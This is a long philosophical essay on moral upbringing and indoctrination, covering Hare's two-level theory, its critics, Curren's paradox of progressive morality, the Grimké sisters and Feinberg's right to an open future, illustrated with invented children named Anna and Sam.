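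Hare explains this guilt by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. In intuitive thinking, people act on simple principles acquired in their upbringing, such as the principle that lying is wrong. In critical thinking, they reason about which principles or acts are right. By thinking critically, Hare concludes that he should lie to the guards. He still holds the principle against lying, with the feelings that go with it, but does not apply it in this case.

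Hare gives several reasons why human beings need the intuitive level. People cannot learn a principle that is too complex. No two situations are exactly alike, so a useful principle has to be general enough to cover many situations that share a few important features. He compares someone without such principles to a driver who never learned to drive, or has forgotten everything, and has to decide afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

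People also deceive themselves, especially under pressure. We can easily believe that a lie that gets us out of trouble does us a lot of good and does others little harm. Hare calls this cooking our thinking, and he believes that firmly rooted feelings help to prevent it. Suppose Anna, now eight, breaks a neighbour's window with a ball and nobody sees. If she has learned to tell the truth unless a lie would do more good, she will soon notice that the neighbour can afford new glass and that her father has had a tiring day. If she simply finds it hard to lie, she may own up before she thinks of these excuses.

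For this reason Hare refused to call such principles "rules of thumb". An engineer feels no guilt about ignoring a rule of thumb on a particular job, whereas guilt makes it hard to argue oneself out of a moral principle.

Hare thinks that adults also need the strong feelings that children acquire early, so these feelings are more than a substitute for reasons that toddlers cannot follow. He imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" (a name he took from George Orwell's *1984*), who is incapable of it and has to get every principle from other people by education or imitation. Real people are a mixture of the two, in proportions that vary from person to person and from moment to moment. So Anna's father needs his habit of honesty for much the same reasons that she needs hers.

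Hare did not think instilling these reactions was the whole of moral education, pointing out that one can do the same sort of thing even to a dog.

### How adults should choose the rules

Critical thinking, as Hare describes it, relies only on the logic of moral words, not on moral intuitions. According to this logic, moral judgements are universal, so a person who says that he ought to do something must accept the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which he is one of the other people involved. They are also prescriptive, which means that someone who sincerely accepts a judgement wants people to act on it.

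In the picnic case, the father therefore has to imagine being his disappointed children, his friend, and his friend's wife, and he can accept only the judgement that is best overall for everyone. Hare concludes that critical thinking leads to the same verdicts as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, counted equally. McDonough (1992) illustrates this in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*. If I want to park where your bicycle is standing, I should move it if my preference is stronger than yours, and leave it if yours is stronger.

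Parents can use the same method to decide which principles to teach. They should ask how much good a principle does when people in their society generally accept it, which Hare calls its acceptance utility. He gives the example of seat belts. If wearing a belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 per cent, a sensible person always wears one, even though a novelist could write a convincing story about a driver whose belt trapped him in a burning car. Similarly, cases in which honesty turns out badly are no reason to stop teaching children to be honest, unless they are common or serious enough to outweigh the rest.

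The principle that would do most good if everyone followed it perfectly may not be the best one to teach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna is tempted to lie 200 times while she is growing up. Ten of these lies would each do 5 units more good than the truth, and the other 190 would each do 1 unit of harm. If her father teaches her never to lie, she misses 50 units of good. If he teaches her to lie whenever it would do more good, suppose she tells all 10 useful lies but also mistakes 60 harmful ones for useful ones. Her lies then do 50 units of good and 60 units of harm, so the simple rule has the better result. The flexible rule would have been better if Anna never made mistakes.

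If she misjudged only 40 of the harmful lies, the flexible rule would do better. So the best rule for a child depends on how well she reasons, and it presumably changes as she gets older. This gives parents a reason to relax their rules other than pressure from a teenager. Hare similarly thought that philosophy cannot settle when an adult should rely on critical thinking, because the answer depends on that person's powers of thought and strength of character.

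Hare also claims to give people a way to judge an upbringing from outside it. He says that someone who questions the dispositions her upbringing gave her cannot use those same dispositions to answer the question. Critical thinking is supposed to avoid this circularity because it relies only on logic.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, did not believe that logic could settle so much. A libertarian and a socialist can use the word "ought" in the same sense and apply their principles to everybody, themselves included, and still disagree about taxing the rich to feed the poor. Nagel concluded that Hare had relied, without acknowledging it, on the moral intuition that nobody should prefer his own lesser good to someone else's greater good. Nagel respected this intuition but noted that not everyone shares it. If he is right, parents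 who use critical thinking to choose rules are already relying on a value, which they may well have acquired in their own upbringing.

Nagel accepted that people should have firm inhibitions, such as an overwhelming revulsion against torture, but he doubted Hare's explanation of them. If Anna tells the other children a secret that Sam trusted her with, she will probably feel that she has wronged Sam. On Hare's theory, the ultimate reason for not betraying friends is that people do better, on the whole, when they are firmly reluctant to do it. Nagel found it implausible that our horror of personal betrayal is just a product of useful training.

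### Two levels in one mind

McDonough criticises Hare's account of moral education in particular. He argues that moral rules conflict far more often than Hare supposes, and that many of them, such as "be kind to your friends", take a good deal of judgement to apply. People would therefore often have to resort to critical thinking, in which they would consider only the total satisfaction of preferences. The conclusions they reached would often clash with the feelings they had learned. He concludes that Hare's moral education would train children to hold two conflicting sets of standards at once, which he calls "schizophrenic", in the loose sense of a divided mind.

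One of McDonough's examples comes from Hare. An aircraft has crashed and is on fire, and a man who has escaped has time to rescue one more person. He can save his son or a distinguished surgeon, who would go on to save many of the injured. Hare replies that in real life the man is unlikely to know enough to be confident that he should save the surgeon. He adds that a well-brought-up man attaches such importance to family loyalty that he will probably save his son anyway. McDonough objects that the man's good upbringing then leads him to do what Hare's theory counts as wrong, and that he could know this while doing it, which would make his principles no more than "useful fictions".

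One defence is that people do the two kinds of thinking at different times. In McDonough's comparison, tennis players react by instinct during a match and study their shots on video afterwards. But Hare weakened this defence in 1988 when he conceded that nearly everything people do also trains them to do it again, so they should apply the critical standard to almost all their acts to some degree. McDonough thinks this makes the problem worse, because people would have to be archangels and proles at the same moment.

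Hare saw no reason why a person could not hold moral principles and keep their purpose in mind at the same time. In *Moral Thinking* he noted that a commander in battle can think at once about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is clearly true of rules of thumb, which a commander drops without regret when they stop helping him to win. But Hare had insisted that moral principles are not mere rules of thumb. Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, pressed the objection in 1988. He argued that moral feelings are a way of seeing a situation, and that nobody can see it that way while regarding those feelings as merely a means to satisfying as many preferences as possible.

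McDonough probably exaggerates how much damage a divided mind would do. People often break a promise for a good reason and feel bad about it, and Hare's man at the Berlin Wall seems admirable, not disturbed. Williams's objection is harder to answer because it is about what happens when people learn what their feelings are for. Suppose Anna, at sixteen, asks her father why she feels so bad about letting Sam down. He replies that people who feel bad about such things keep more of their promises, which does good on the whole. She might believe him and still think he has left Sam out. She might also begin to feel less bad. If explaining the feeling tends to weaken it, parents who accept Hare's theory have a reason to keep the explanation to themselves.

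### Who knows the real reason?

Williams also raised a political worry about that possibility. He coined the phrase "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for an arrangement in which an enlightened few know that morality rests on utilitarianism and everyone else follows simpler rules without knowing why. His main target was the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. McDonough makes a similar complaint about Hare, comparing Hare's principles with Plato's "noble lies", the useful falsehoods that the rulers of Plato's ideal city tell their citizens.

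Hare denied that he wanted to divide the human race into archangels and proles, saying that we "all share the characteristics of both to limited and varying degrees". He also argued that we cannot all behave like proles all the time, because somebody has to use critical thinking to select the principles. But this shows only that some people must think critically. He allowed that people might rely on principles selected by others they trust, and a society in which most people did so permanently could have very good rules.

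In upbringing, the two levels of moral thinking do belong to different people. Anna's father thinks about which rules are worth having, and four-year-old Anna receives them. Unlike a colonial governor, he wants the arrangement to end, which is the aim Hare described in 1964. He also intends to explain what the rules are for once she can understand. If she would stop accepting a rule after learning its purpose, he has some reason to doubt whether he should teach it.

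So Hare's two-level theory needs his earlier test. The benefits of people accepting a rule might justify teaching it to them, but they would equally justify keeping people obedient, if that worked. Peters believed that very few people ever reach the autonomous level, which raises a further difficulty. If he was right, the arrangement would last a lifetime for most people, however sincerely their parents wanted it to end.

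### Four tests and one kind parent

Aims are also difficult to check. Lang asks whether Hare expects indoctrinators to admit what they are doing. Many parents do not know their own aims very well, and a company could say that it wants the users of its AI system to think for themselves whether or not that is true. The philosopher Ivan Snook, who broadly shared Hare's view, replied that this makes indoctrination hard to prove but does not change what the word means. That seems right, since lying depends on intention even though it can be hard to prove. Snook also suggested that a teacher's methods and content can be evidence of the teacher's aim.

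A more serious problem is that teachers may not achieve what they aim at. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, describes a teacher who tries to make his students believe that premarital sex is sinful, but some of them are not listening. He aims to indoctrinate those students but does not succeed. Casement also describes a teacher who presents three views about stealing and wants his students to choose among them. This teacher believes that stealing is wrong, and although he never says so, it shows. Some of the students are in awe of him and adopt his view uncritically. By Hare's test, no indoctrination took place, but Casement thinks that it did, and that philosophers missed it because they were looking at the teacher instead of the learner.

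Merry, in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, sets out four tests for indoctrination from this literature, based on method, content, intention and outcome, and finds a difficulty with each. The tests lead to different conclusions about parents like the following one.

Sam's mother is warm and patient. She believes that family always comes first, and she has told Sam so since he was small, as something everybody knows. She explains why, asks what he thinks and never punishes him for arguing. She hopes that he will make up his own mind. But whenever he disagrees with her about the family, she looks hurt and goes quiet without realizing it, and Sam notices. At sixteen, he plans to miss visiting a friend in hospital because his cousin is having a party. Anna asks him why the party matters more. He says, "She's family", and when Anna asks again, he can't see what else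 she wants to know.

| Test | What makes teaching indoctrination | Did Sam's mother indoctrinate him? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | It bypasses the child's reason | Probably not |
| Content | It presents uncertain beliefs as certain | Yes |
| Aim | The teacher wants the child not to question the beliefs | No |
| Outcome | The child ends up unable or unwilling to reassess the beliefs | Yes, as far as anyone can tell at sixteen |

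She passes the method test because she gave reasons and used no threats. Her hurt looks did put pressure on Sam, but almost every parent would fail a test that ruled out involuntary expressions.

Under the content test, she indoctrinated Sam, because reasonable people disagree about how far family should come first. The result would be the same if Sam had grown up happily arguing with her over dinner. The test would also miss a teacher who made children afraid to question something true and certain, such as arithmetic. Merry thinks the test covers far too much, since most people hold disputable beliefs about such matters as diet or gun control, and nobody would say they had all been indoctrinated.

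On Hare's account of indoctrination, she is not indoctrinating Sam, because she wants him to think for himself. But Hare's remark about the educator's face suggests that she is, because her face falls when Sam disagrees. Hare seems to have assumed that a person's aims and reactions match, and hers don't. She would sincerely say that she would be pleased if Sam disagreed with her.

The outcome test describes Sam best. It fits the signs of indoctrination that Merry quotes from the philosopher John Kleinig, which include falling back on what is supposedly self-evident and finding reasonably clear objections unintelligible. But it could not have helped Sam's mother when he was four. Its result may also change, because even thoroughly brainwashed people sometimes change their minds, and Sam might do so at thirty. And another boy might have shrugged off the same hurt looks, so how the test judges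 a parent can depend partly on the child's temperament.

The tests conflict partly because they apply to different questions. If indoctrination is teaching that leaves people holding beliefs they cannot or will not reassess, then Sam's mother did indoctrinate him. But that alone does not make her blameworthy in the way the German author of the rhyme would be. We have to consider her aim to judge her, whereas whether Sam can assess what she taught him depends on the outcome. Neither her aim nor the outcome shows that her belief about families was worth teaching, which is the primary issue in Michael Hand's more recent theory of moral formation.

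Hare could strengthen his test by requiring people to check whether their aims are being met and to act if they aren't. A gardener who says she wants her tomatoes to grow but never looks at them does not want it very much. Likewise, a mother who wants her son Sam to think for himself has reason to notice that, at nine, he has stopped disagreeing with her about the family, and to wonder why. If she noticed and did nothing, her aim would start to look more like a wish. But she could look carefully, still miss the change, and pass the stronger test, though Sam's mind would be just as closed.

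Sam is unlikely to discover this by asking himself whether his mother indoctrinated him. Thomas Green, an American philosopher of education whom Lang discusses, thought indoctrination succeeds only when people believe they hold their beliefs on good evidence. Sam remembers his mother's explanations and the times she asked for his opinion, so he would probably say he had thought it through. If he began to suspect that he had not, that suspicion would be some evidence that his mind was opening.

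## Can people judge the morality they were raised in?

People can judge much of the morality they grew up with, usually by using one part of it to question another, and often with help from people who grew up differently. But nobody can step completely outside their upbringing to check whether it was sound, and few people question it very far. Sam found it hard to question the rule that family comes first because his mother looked hurt whenever he disagreed. Curren thinks a difficulty remains even for children whose parents avoid this mistake.

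### Loyalty and correction

In *Critical Thinking and the Unity of Virtue*, Curren (1998) asked whether schools could teach children both to be good and to think critically. He collected six objections. Moral education might indoctrinate children, close off ways of life or rely on force. Critical thinking might make them sceptical about morality in general, dismissive of harmless local customs, or willing to free-ride on other people's restraint. Curren thought philosophers had reasonable answers to the worries about force and scepticism, and he set aside those about ways of life and local customs. That left indoctrination and free-riding, where guarding against one seems to increase the risk of the other.

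He called the result the paradox of progressive morality. If upbringing limits people's ability to criticise what it taught them, people raised in a consistent morality cannot scrutinise it from inside or be sure that it is sound. If upbringing does not limit that ability, critical thinking may erode their commitment to act morally and lead them to free-ride on others.

Anna's father taught her to thank relatives, shopkeepers and bus drivers, but he never thanked the woman who cleaned the playgroup. If his training controls what Anna notices, she may overlook cleaners all her life and still think she is polite. If it doesn't, she could ask why she should bother with anyone who can do nothing for her in return.

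One easy solution is to teach only values that hardly anyone disputes. Curren had seen American school districts do this, agreeing on non-violence and mutual respect and leaving out beliefs about gender roles or what makes a family. He thought this was sensible but not enough, since a whole community can be wrong about what it considers beyond dispute. Even uncontroversial teaching is a problem if it stops children from ever thinking beyond it.

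A free-rider can agree that everyone gains from living under shared rules, so pointing this out does not answer her. She wants other people to keep the rules, but breaks them herself when she benefits from doing so.

### How much does upbringing limit criticism?

Upbringing can make people slow to think of a criticism, or make it painful to pursue, without ruling it out. People also have different blind spots. Sam, whose aunt cleans offices, may notice what Anna has missed, and he can tell her. So the limits on each person's criticism don't limit what a society can find out about itself unless everyone has the same ones.

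Vigani argues that early habits are unlikely to become entrenched enough to undermine critical reflection, because adults start teaching children to reflect long before habituation is complete. Yet she also draws on the psychologist Wendy Wood, who calls habits "sticky" because the kind of memory that stores them protects them from change. Both claims can be true, since Anna may be able to see that she should thank cleaners and still go months without doing it.

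The word "consistent" in the first half of Curren's dilemma matters too, because hardly any real morality is consistent. Anna's father told her to thank people who help her, but his example taught her that the cleaner didn't count. She can catch that contradiction using only what he taught her. If he had also taught her that cleaners are a lower sort of person who deserve no thanks, his teaching would have been consistent but worse. Curren makes a similar point about Socrates, who questioned people to expose contradictions in their beliefs. This method can remove contradictions, but it leads people to the truth only if their initial beliefs already lean toward it.

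It seems that people can find many of the faults in their moral upbringing but can never be sure they have found them all. This may not be a special defect of upbringing. A person with no upbringing would be worse off, because she would have no moral beliefs to test and nothing to test them with.

### Does criticism dissolve commitment?

People who worry about free-riding are rather quick to assume that because critical thinking can lead to it, it will. Suppose that at nineteen Anna shares a flat with three friends, and they all put money into a jar for food. She can ask why she should pay when nobody counts the money without being convinced that she shouldn't. She may decide that she owes it to her friends, or find no good answer and still feel too uncomfortable to stop paying.

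In 1998 Curren considered the second possibility, that people's judgement can change before their feelings do, so that they see faults in their morality while still feeling bound by it. Progress would then take place between generations. But feelings hold people to the bad parts of a morality as firmly as to the good. The discomfort that keeps Anna paying into the jar would also keep a snob from eating with his cleaner, even after he decided there was nothing wrong with it.

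The Irish philosopher Dunne (1998), in *Deconstructing a Dilemma*, replied that the paradox depends on a distorted picture of reason, in which a thinker detaches herself from all her involvements and accepts only what passes some independent test. Reasoning of that kind would dissolve most people's morality, and anyone who fell short of it would look indoctrinated. Dunne thinks people learn about morality mainly by coming to see things differently while taking part in practices they did not invent. On this view, it matters whether someone is perceptive or obtuse as well as whether she is critical or gullible. Indoctrination and free-riding both happen, but they are failures of moral learning rather than its only two outcomes.

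Dunne is persuasive about how people change their minds. Anna is more likely to start thanking cleaners after a summer of cleaning hotel rooms while guests ignore her than after an argument about the concept of gratitude. But a change in how someone sees things can also be for the worse, and his reply gives her no way to tell whether her own change is for the better or the worse.

### A habit of asking for reasons

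Curren preferred habituation into reasoning itself to the other solutions he listed. Adults would train children from early on to give adequate reasons for what they do and to respect the adequate reasons others give. Children raised this way would think of themselves as both moral and devoted to the truth. They would not free-ride, because making an exception of oneself conflicts with wanting to be moral, and their devotion to truth would lead them to examine even the basic parts of their morality.

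In *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (2015), the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams recalls a childhood of roughly this kind. His Calvinist family constantly gave and questioned reasons about right and wrong, and the children joined in more vigorously as they grew up. As an adult he decided that his parents could have said more about the virtues, but he still thinks they were right to stress what they did. One man's memory is slight evidence, and a sceptic would expect someone to approve of the morality that formed him, but his account does describe an upbringing with firm moral content in which argument was normal.

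Curren's proposal does not fully resolve the worry about free-riding, because children acquire the wish to be moral from their upbringing and could come to question that wish too. Adults also teach them what counts as an adequate reason, and families differ on whether "because people like us don't do that" is one.

In 2013 Curren returned to the question of motives. The trust and loyalty that help a child learn from her parents may also stop her from criticising them, so Curren looked for motives that could counter this and found one in Aristotle's claim that people naturally desire to know. Aristotle rejected a theory of the good that his own friends had introduced, because he thought piety requires honouring truth above friends. Loyalty might likewise give a pupil a reason to criticise a teacher's beliefs, since she can honour the teacher by keeping the teacher's commitment to truth and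 giving up some of those beliefs.

Curren then drew on self-determination theory, an account of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people everywhere need competence, relationships in which they feel valued, and autonomy, meaning that they direct their own lives. According to the theory, learners are more likely to adopt a value as their own when adults give a reason that means something to them, acknowledge what they would rather do, and put little pressure on them. Curren concluded that moral education should never threaten learners with rejection for seeing the limits of their teachers or community, and that adults should say openly that the young may come to understand things their elders did not.

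This identifies what went wrong for Sam, who could see from his mother's face that he would lose something by disagreeing. It is good practical advice, though it helps children commit to values more than it helps them correct those values. The same warmth and explanations could lead a child to embrace a prejudice wholeheartedly. Permission to disagree protects her, but only if she has some reason to use it.

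### An invisible community

Annas, who compares virtue to a skill whose learners need reasons, thinks that learning a virtue can give someone a reason to question the morality she was raised in. A child learns courage in a particular family, religion and country. But as she becomes brave, she comes to share concerns and ideals with brave people everywhere, most of whom she will never meet. Annas calls this an "invisible" community of the brave, in contrast to the visible community of family and friends. Someone who belongs to it can see that her family or country falls short. The blog post *Virtue is Subversive* (2013) illustrates the idea with a tribe whose members think it all right to cheat people from north of the river. Someone who learned honesty in that tribe, and then admired it in foreigners, could conclude that the tribe's view of honesty was itself dishonest.

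At the hotel, Anna might work under a supervisor who greets everybody by name, including the man who empties the bins. She recognises the consideration her father taught her and, judging him by that standard, sees that he left some people out.

Adams questions whether a soldier's courage and a cancer patient's have much in common beyond the name, which is a reason to doubt that everyone with the same virtue forms one community. A person also has to decide who belongs to such a community, and she will begin with the ideas about courage or honesty that she grew up with. If her town confuses courage with a readiness to fight, the strangers she admires as brave may all be people who are quick to fight.

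Annas admits that few people criticise their upbringing in this way. She thinks this is because they do not want to be pulled away from communities that give them real comfort and support, so they make excuses for those communities or ignore their faults. Curren finds this more convincing than blaming selfishness. He grants that Annas may have shown how moral progress is possible, but he looked to other motives because he wanted to know how to make it less rare.

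Some people who act against those around them do not feel that they are abandoning the morality they were raised in. Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, discusses rescuers of Jews during the Holocaust who said afterwards that they had done nothing unusual. They thought they were doing what anyone would do, although most people around them did not help. They apparently believed they were following ordinary standards, which fits the view that people can oppose their society with ideals they learned in it.

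### Mending the ship at sea

The philosopher John McDowell thinks that people always make moral criticisms from within an outlook they inherited. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, quotes his view that ethical thinking is under a "standing obligation" to reflect on and criticise its own standards. McDowell borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors have to repair on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Similarly, Anna can question her father's rule about thanks by relying on her belief that people deserve respect, and later question that belief by relying on something else.

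On this account, nobody can check their moral beliefs from outside all upbringing, so the lack of such a check is no reason to distrust every moral belief. Birondo (2016), in *Virtue and Prejudice*, thinks the image of a ship repaired at sea still leaves something out. He imagines farmers who value cooperation and trust, and herders in dangerous hills who are quick to use violence. The farmers may think their own way of life is better. But if they only give the herders reasons and never take any from them, they are prejudiced, and they may miss a good reason to be less trusting. Birondo wants the ship to be "porous", so that people can take in reasons from those whose outlooks differ.

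It is less clear what happens when a whole moral outlook collapses at once. Schuringa discusses the Crow people of North America, whose idea of courage centred on warfare and on "counting coups", a practice that included showing a readiness to die rather than give up territory. When white encroachment ended that warfare, nobody could count coups any more. The philosopher Jonathan Lear suggests that their chief, Plenty Coups, may have responded by coming to think of courage as daring to listen to hard messages, and by urging his people towards education. Schuringa argues that his practical wisdom lasted while the outlook around it changed. If so, the ability to see what matters can outlive the way of life in which someone learned it. But Plenty Coups changed his idea of courage because other people had made the old way of life impossible, not because he judged it to be wrong.

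### Two sisters from Charleston

Sarah and Angelina Grimké judged the morality they were raised in to be wrong. They grew up in Charleston, South Carolina, in the early nineteenth century, the daughters of a judge in a rich family that held many people in slavery. As a girl, Sarah secretly taught her enslaved maid to read at night, and she later wrote that "we defied the laws of South Carolina". In her twenties she met Quakers, a Christian group that had long forbidden its members to own slaves, and in 1821 she moved to Philadelphia to live among them. Angelina, who was twelve years younger, first tried to turn her Presbyterian congregation against slavery. It eventually expelled her, and she joined her sister. In 1836 she published *An Appeal to the Christian Women of the South*, and the sisters went on to give lectures in New England against slavery.

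The Grimké sisters seem to have relied largely on parts of the morality they were raised in to criticize other parts. Angelina argued mostly from the Bible, which her readers already accepted, including the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated. But Charleston's ministers read the same Bible and found that it permitted slavery, so shared texts alone did not settle the question. Both sisters had also seen enslaved people whipped, and they described it in print. Their upbringing had taught them to discount this evidence but had not stopped them from seeing it.

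The sisters also needed outside help. Sarah met people who lived decently without slaves and thought slavery a sin, and when Angelina's own community rejected her, another would take her in. This bears out Annas's point about comfort and support, though the community that helped them was visible.

The image of the ship is least reassuring about whose reasons count. Enslaved people in the Grimkés' house could have explained what was wrong with slavery better than any Quaker, but the morality of white Charleston protected slavery by teaching that nobody needed to listen to them. A slaveholder could reflect sincerely on his standards every evening, consult everyone whose opinion he respected, and find nothing to change. When a morality excludes the people it harms, criticism from within is therefore not enough unless the critic also starts taking their reasons into account.

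White Charleston's morality also taught honesty, mercy and the care of children, and the Grimké sisters used some of those teachings to criticize the rest. A wholly bad and consistent morality would give a critic no such teachings to use, but it is probably rare, since a society that taught no honesty or care would hardly last long enough to pass it on. The more common danger is a mixed morality, whose good parts make people feel they need not examine the bad ones. Most of the Grimkés' brothers and sisters grew up in the same house with the same Bible and did not become abolitionists.

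## What could justify shaping someone who cannot yet agree?

Adults may shape a child who cannot yet agree to it, but none of the reasons parents usually give is enough by itself. They tend to say that somebody has to do it, that it is for the child's own good, that she will be glad of it one day, or that what they are teaching is right. A slaveholding father in Charleston could have said all four about how he raised his children. Examining how each reason could also be used to defend his teaching helps identify the conditions for a justified upbringing.

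### Somebody has to do it

Nobody can leave a child unshaped, because a child whose parents teach her no values will pick some up elsewhere. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes the political theorist William Galston's remark that families "cannot help shaping children in specific ways". Merry gives the example of a young child asking what happens when people die. Parents may answer that God will judge us, that we will be reborn or that we cease to exist, and few go through the alternatives. A parent who changes the subject also teaches something, perhaps that death is too frightening to talk about.

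Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, argues that education cannot succeed without indoctrination, because a child has to absorb some of a community's values before she can take a meaningful part in its life. He thinks indoctrination shapes people's values as well as their beliefs, and so affects how they will weigh evidence they have not yet met. He accepts that it can harm people by preventing them from expressing themselves authentically.

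Something will shape children's tastes, but it does not follow that a cereal company may do it, or that it may steer them towards its own products. The managers of a company that advertises sugary cereal to four-year-olds might say truthfully that children will end up liking some cereal, and that if the company stops advertising, a competitor will decide which. Few people would accept this as a defence.

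The argument helps Anna's father against anyone who thinks he should have waited until she could discuss property, since the playgroup would have taught her its own rule in the meantime. But it helps him only with matters that cannot wait. Anna will have some attitude to other people's belongings by the age of five, whereas she can easily reach sixteen without having any attitude to inheritance tax. If he drills her in his opinions about the tax, he cannot claim that he had to.

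### Her own good

Young children cannot look after their own interests, so it seems natural to let adults shape them for the children's benefit. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that people who hold rights over a child have a duty to ensure that the arrangement is in the child's best interest, and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights than most people think.

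But much moral teaching mainly benefits other people. When Anna had to give back the truck, Sam gained. A father who thought only of her interests might teach her to return things only when somebody is watching. Honest people probably do better on the whole in a decent playgroup, but he would be wrong to raise her to steal even in a town where thieves prospered.

A child's good also depends partly on her upbringing. Suppose a widower who is afraid of being left alone raises his son to love the family farm and dread strangers. The son stays, is happy there, and would be miserable anywhere else. The father can truthfully say that staying is good for his son, but only because he raised him that way. *The child in the moral order* tests adults' authority over children with an imaginary society, the Namuh ("human" backwards), which has a subordinate class. Someone could try to defend this society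 by showing that its people are happier overall and that the subordinate class prospers, but most of us would still want to know why members of that class may not run their own lives, and whether they ever will.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg recognised that parents partly create the interests they are supposed to serve. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", he argued that adults should protect the choices a child will be able to make when she grows up. A two-year-old cannot yet exercise freedom of religion, for example, but her parents could ruin that freedom before she grows up. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), which discusses the essay, cites his comparison with cutting off a baby's legs, which would violate her right to walk before she could use it. The trustee sometimes has to protect these rights from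 the child, who may want to leave school at ten, and sometimes from her parents.

Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Some Amish parents refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen, and the Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Burger worried that two more years of compulsory school would let the state influence the children's religious future. Feinberg objected that the state should step in only to give the children the best chance of deciding for themselves, and that Burger had shown little concern for their interest in choosing their own work.

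Galston finds the open future implausible as an ideal because all parents narrow their children's choices. Murdoch replies that Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by example and instruction, and objected only to influence that removes the grown child's freedom to choose. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, denies that this is a separate right, because the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights. He may well be right about that. Trying to give a child as many options as possible would also be hopeless, since Anna can't learn to swim during the hours she spends on the violin. A more modest requirement is that parents leave her able to consider other ways of living and take one up. Violin lessons meet this requirement, but the farmer's upbringing of his son does not.

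### She will be glad of it one day

Suppose Anna's father had taught her, warmly and skilfully, that a wife should obey her husband. At thirty she obeys hers and sincerely thanks her father for the lesson. Another father teaches his daughter that husbands and wives are equals, and she thanks him too. If later endorsement justified an upbringing, it would justify both of these, although they contradict each other. It would also favour the more thorough parent. A father who taught obedience clumsily, and whose daughter absorbed only half the lesson and quarrels with him about it, would not be justified, while a father who taught the same lesson effectively would be.

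Justifying the shaping of someone's values by their later endorsement is circular. Shaping that works well enough causes the person to approve of it, so their approval cannot show that the shaping was right.

Anna's thanks are good evidence that her father taught her well only if she would probably not have thanked him for a bad upbringing. Suppose a neighbour thinks it equally likely that he taught her well or badly. If, to use invented numbers, 95 out of 100 well-taught daughters thank their fathers and 90 out of 100 badly taught ones do too, Anna's thanks raise the chance that he taught her well from 50 to only about 51 per cent. If the daughters have learned to examine what their parents taught them, perhaps 80 of the well-taught ones and 20 of the others would give thanks, and Anna's thanks would raise the chance to 80 per cent. Later endorsement is therefore useful evidence of a good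 upbringing when the person could easily have withheld it.

Parents can be right to shape a child's behavior even if the child never comes to approve of it. A man may resent his parents all his life for stopping him from bullying his brother, even though they were right to stop him.

Self-determination raises a related puzzle. A person seems to need a finished self to shape her own life, but she cannot have made that self without already having one. Feinberg replied that no child is wholly unformed. She inherits some bias and contributes more to her own character as it develops. A stubborn girl and a placid one would come out of the same home with different values, so Anna's approval at thirty is partly her own. But Murdoch notes that if parents suppress a child's early leanings and shut out other influences, the child may play an ever smaller part in forming her character. The circularity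 is therefore greatest in the most controlling homes, where parents may also be the most confident that their children will thank them.

The philosophers Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers, who wrote together on education and responsibility in the 2000s, avoided the circle by asking instead when values that adults implanted in a child count as the child's own. They answered that a value counts as hers if it, and the way she acquired it, leave the adult she becomes able to be morally responsible for what she does because of it. They could not require that she chose the value or approved of it at the time, since nobody could choose their first values. Some implanting is necessary for her to become responsible, because a person with no moral concepts, and no inclination to act on any, could not be responsible for anything.

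Suppose Anna learned honesty from her father's example and explanations. If a violent man comes to the door at night asking for her friend, she can see what is at stake and decide whether to lie. Another woman, whose parents beat her for every fib, may be unable to lie even then. On Haji and Cuypers's account, Anna's honesty is her own in a way that the other woman's is not. Whether someone can weigh a value and decide when to act on it seems a good test of whether the value is her own, and it does not depend on gratitude. The test does not settle whether parents should have taught the value, since a snob can be fully responsible for snobbery his parents should not have taught him.

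### What they are teaching is right

If Anna's father was right to teach respect for other people's belongings, and the farmer was wrong to teach fear of strangers, the obvious explanation is that the first lesson is sound and the second is not. *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), by the philosopher of education Michael Hand, gives the fullest recent defence of this view. Parents and teachers want children to follow moral standards and believe they are justified. But reasonable people disagree about morality, and Hand thinks that teaching a disputed belief as if it were known to be true is indoctrination. He answers that some basic standards are beyond reasonable dispute.

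In *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018), Hand argues that people need shared moral standards because of the conditions they live in. They are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, they care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and there is not enough of everything to go round. Groups are therefore always liable to fight and to stop cooperating, as are children sharing one truck in a playgroup. Sympathy and self-interest help, but not reliably, so people also need to hold themselves and one another to certain standards. Hand's list forbids killing, harming, stealing, extorting, lying and cheating, and requires people to be fair, keep their promises and help those in need.

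For Hand, a person subscribes to a standard if she intends to comply with it, feels bad about breaking it and complies by habit. The standard is moral if she also expects everybody to comply and supports some penalty for those who don't. Adults can produce all this in a child by telling her what to do, rewarding and punishing her, setting an example and letting her see how they react to other people's conduct. Hand calls this moral formation and distinguishes it from moral inquiry, in which children examine the reasons for and against a standard.

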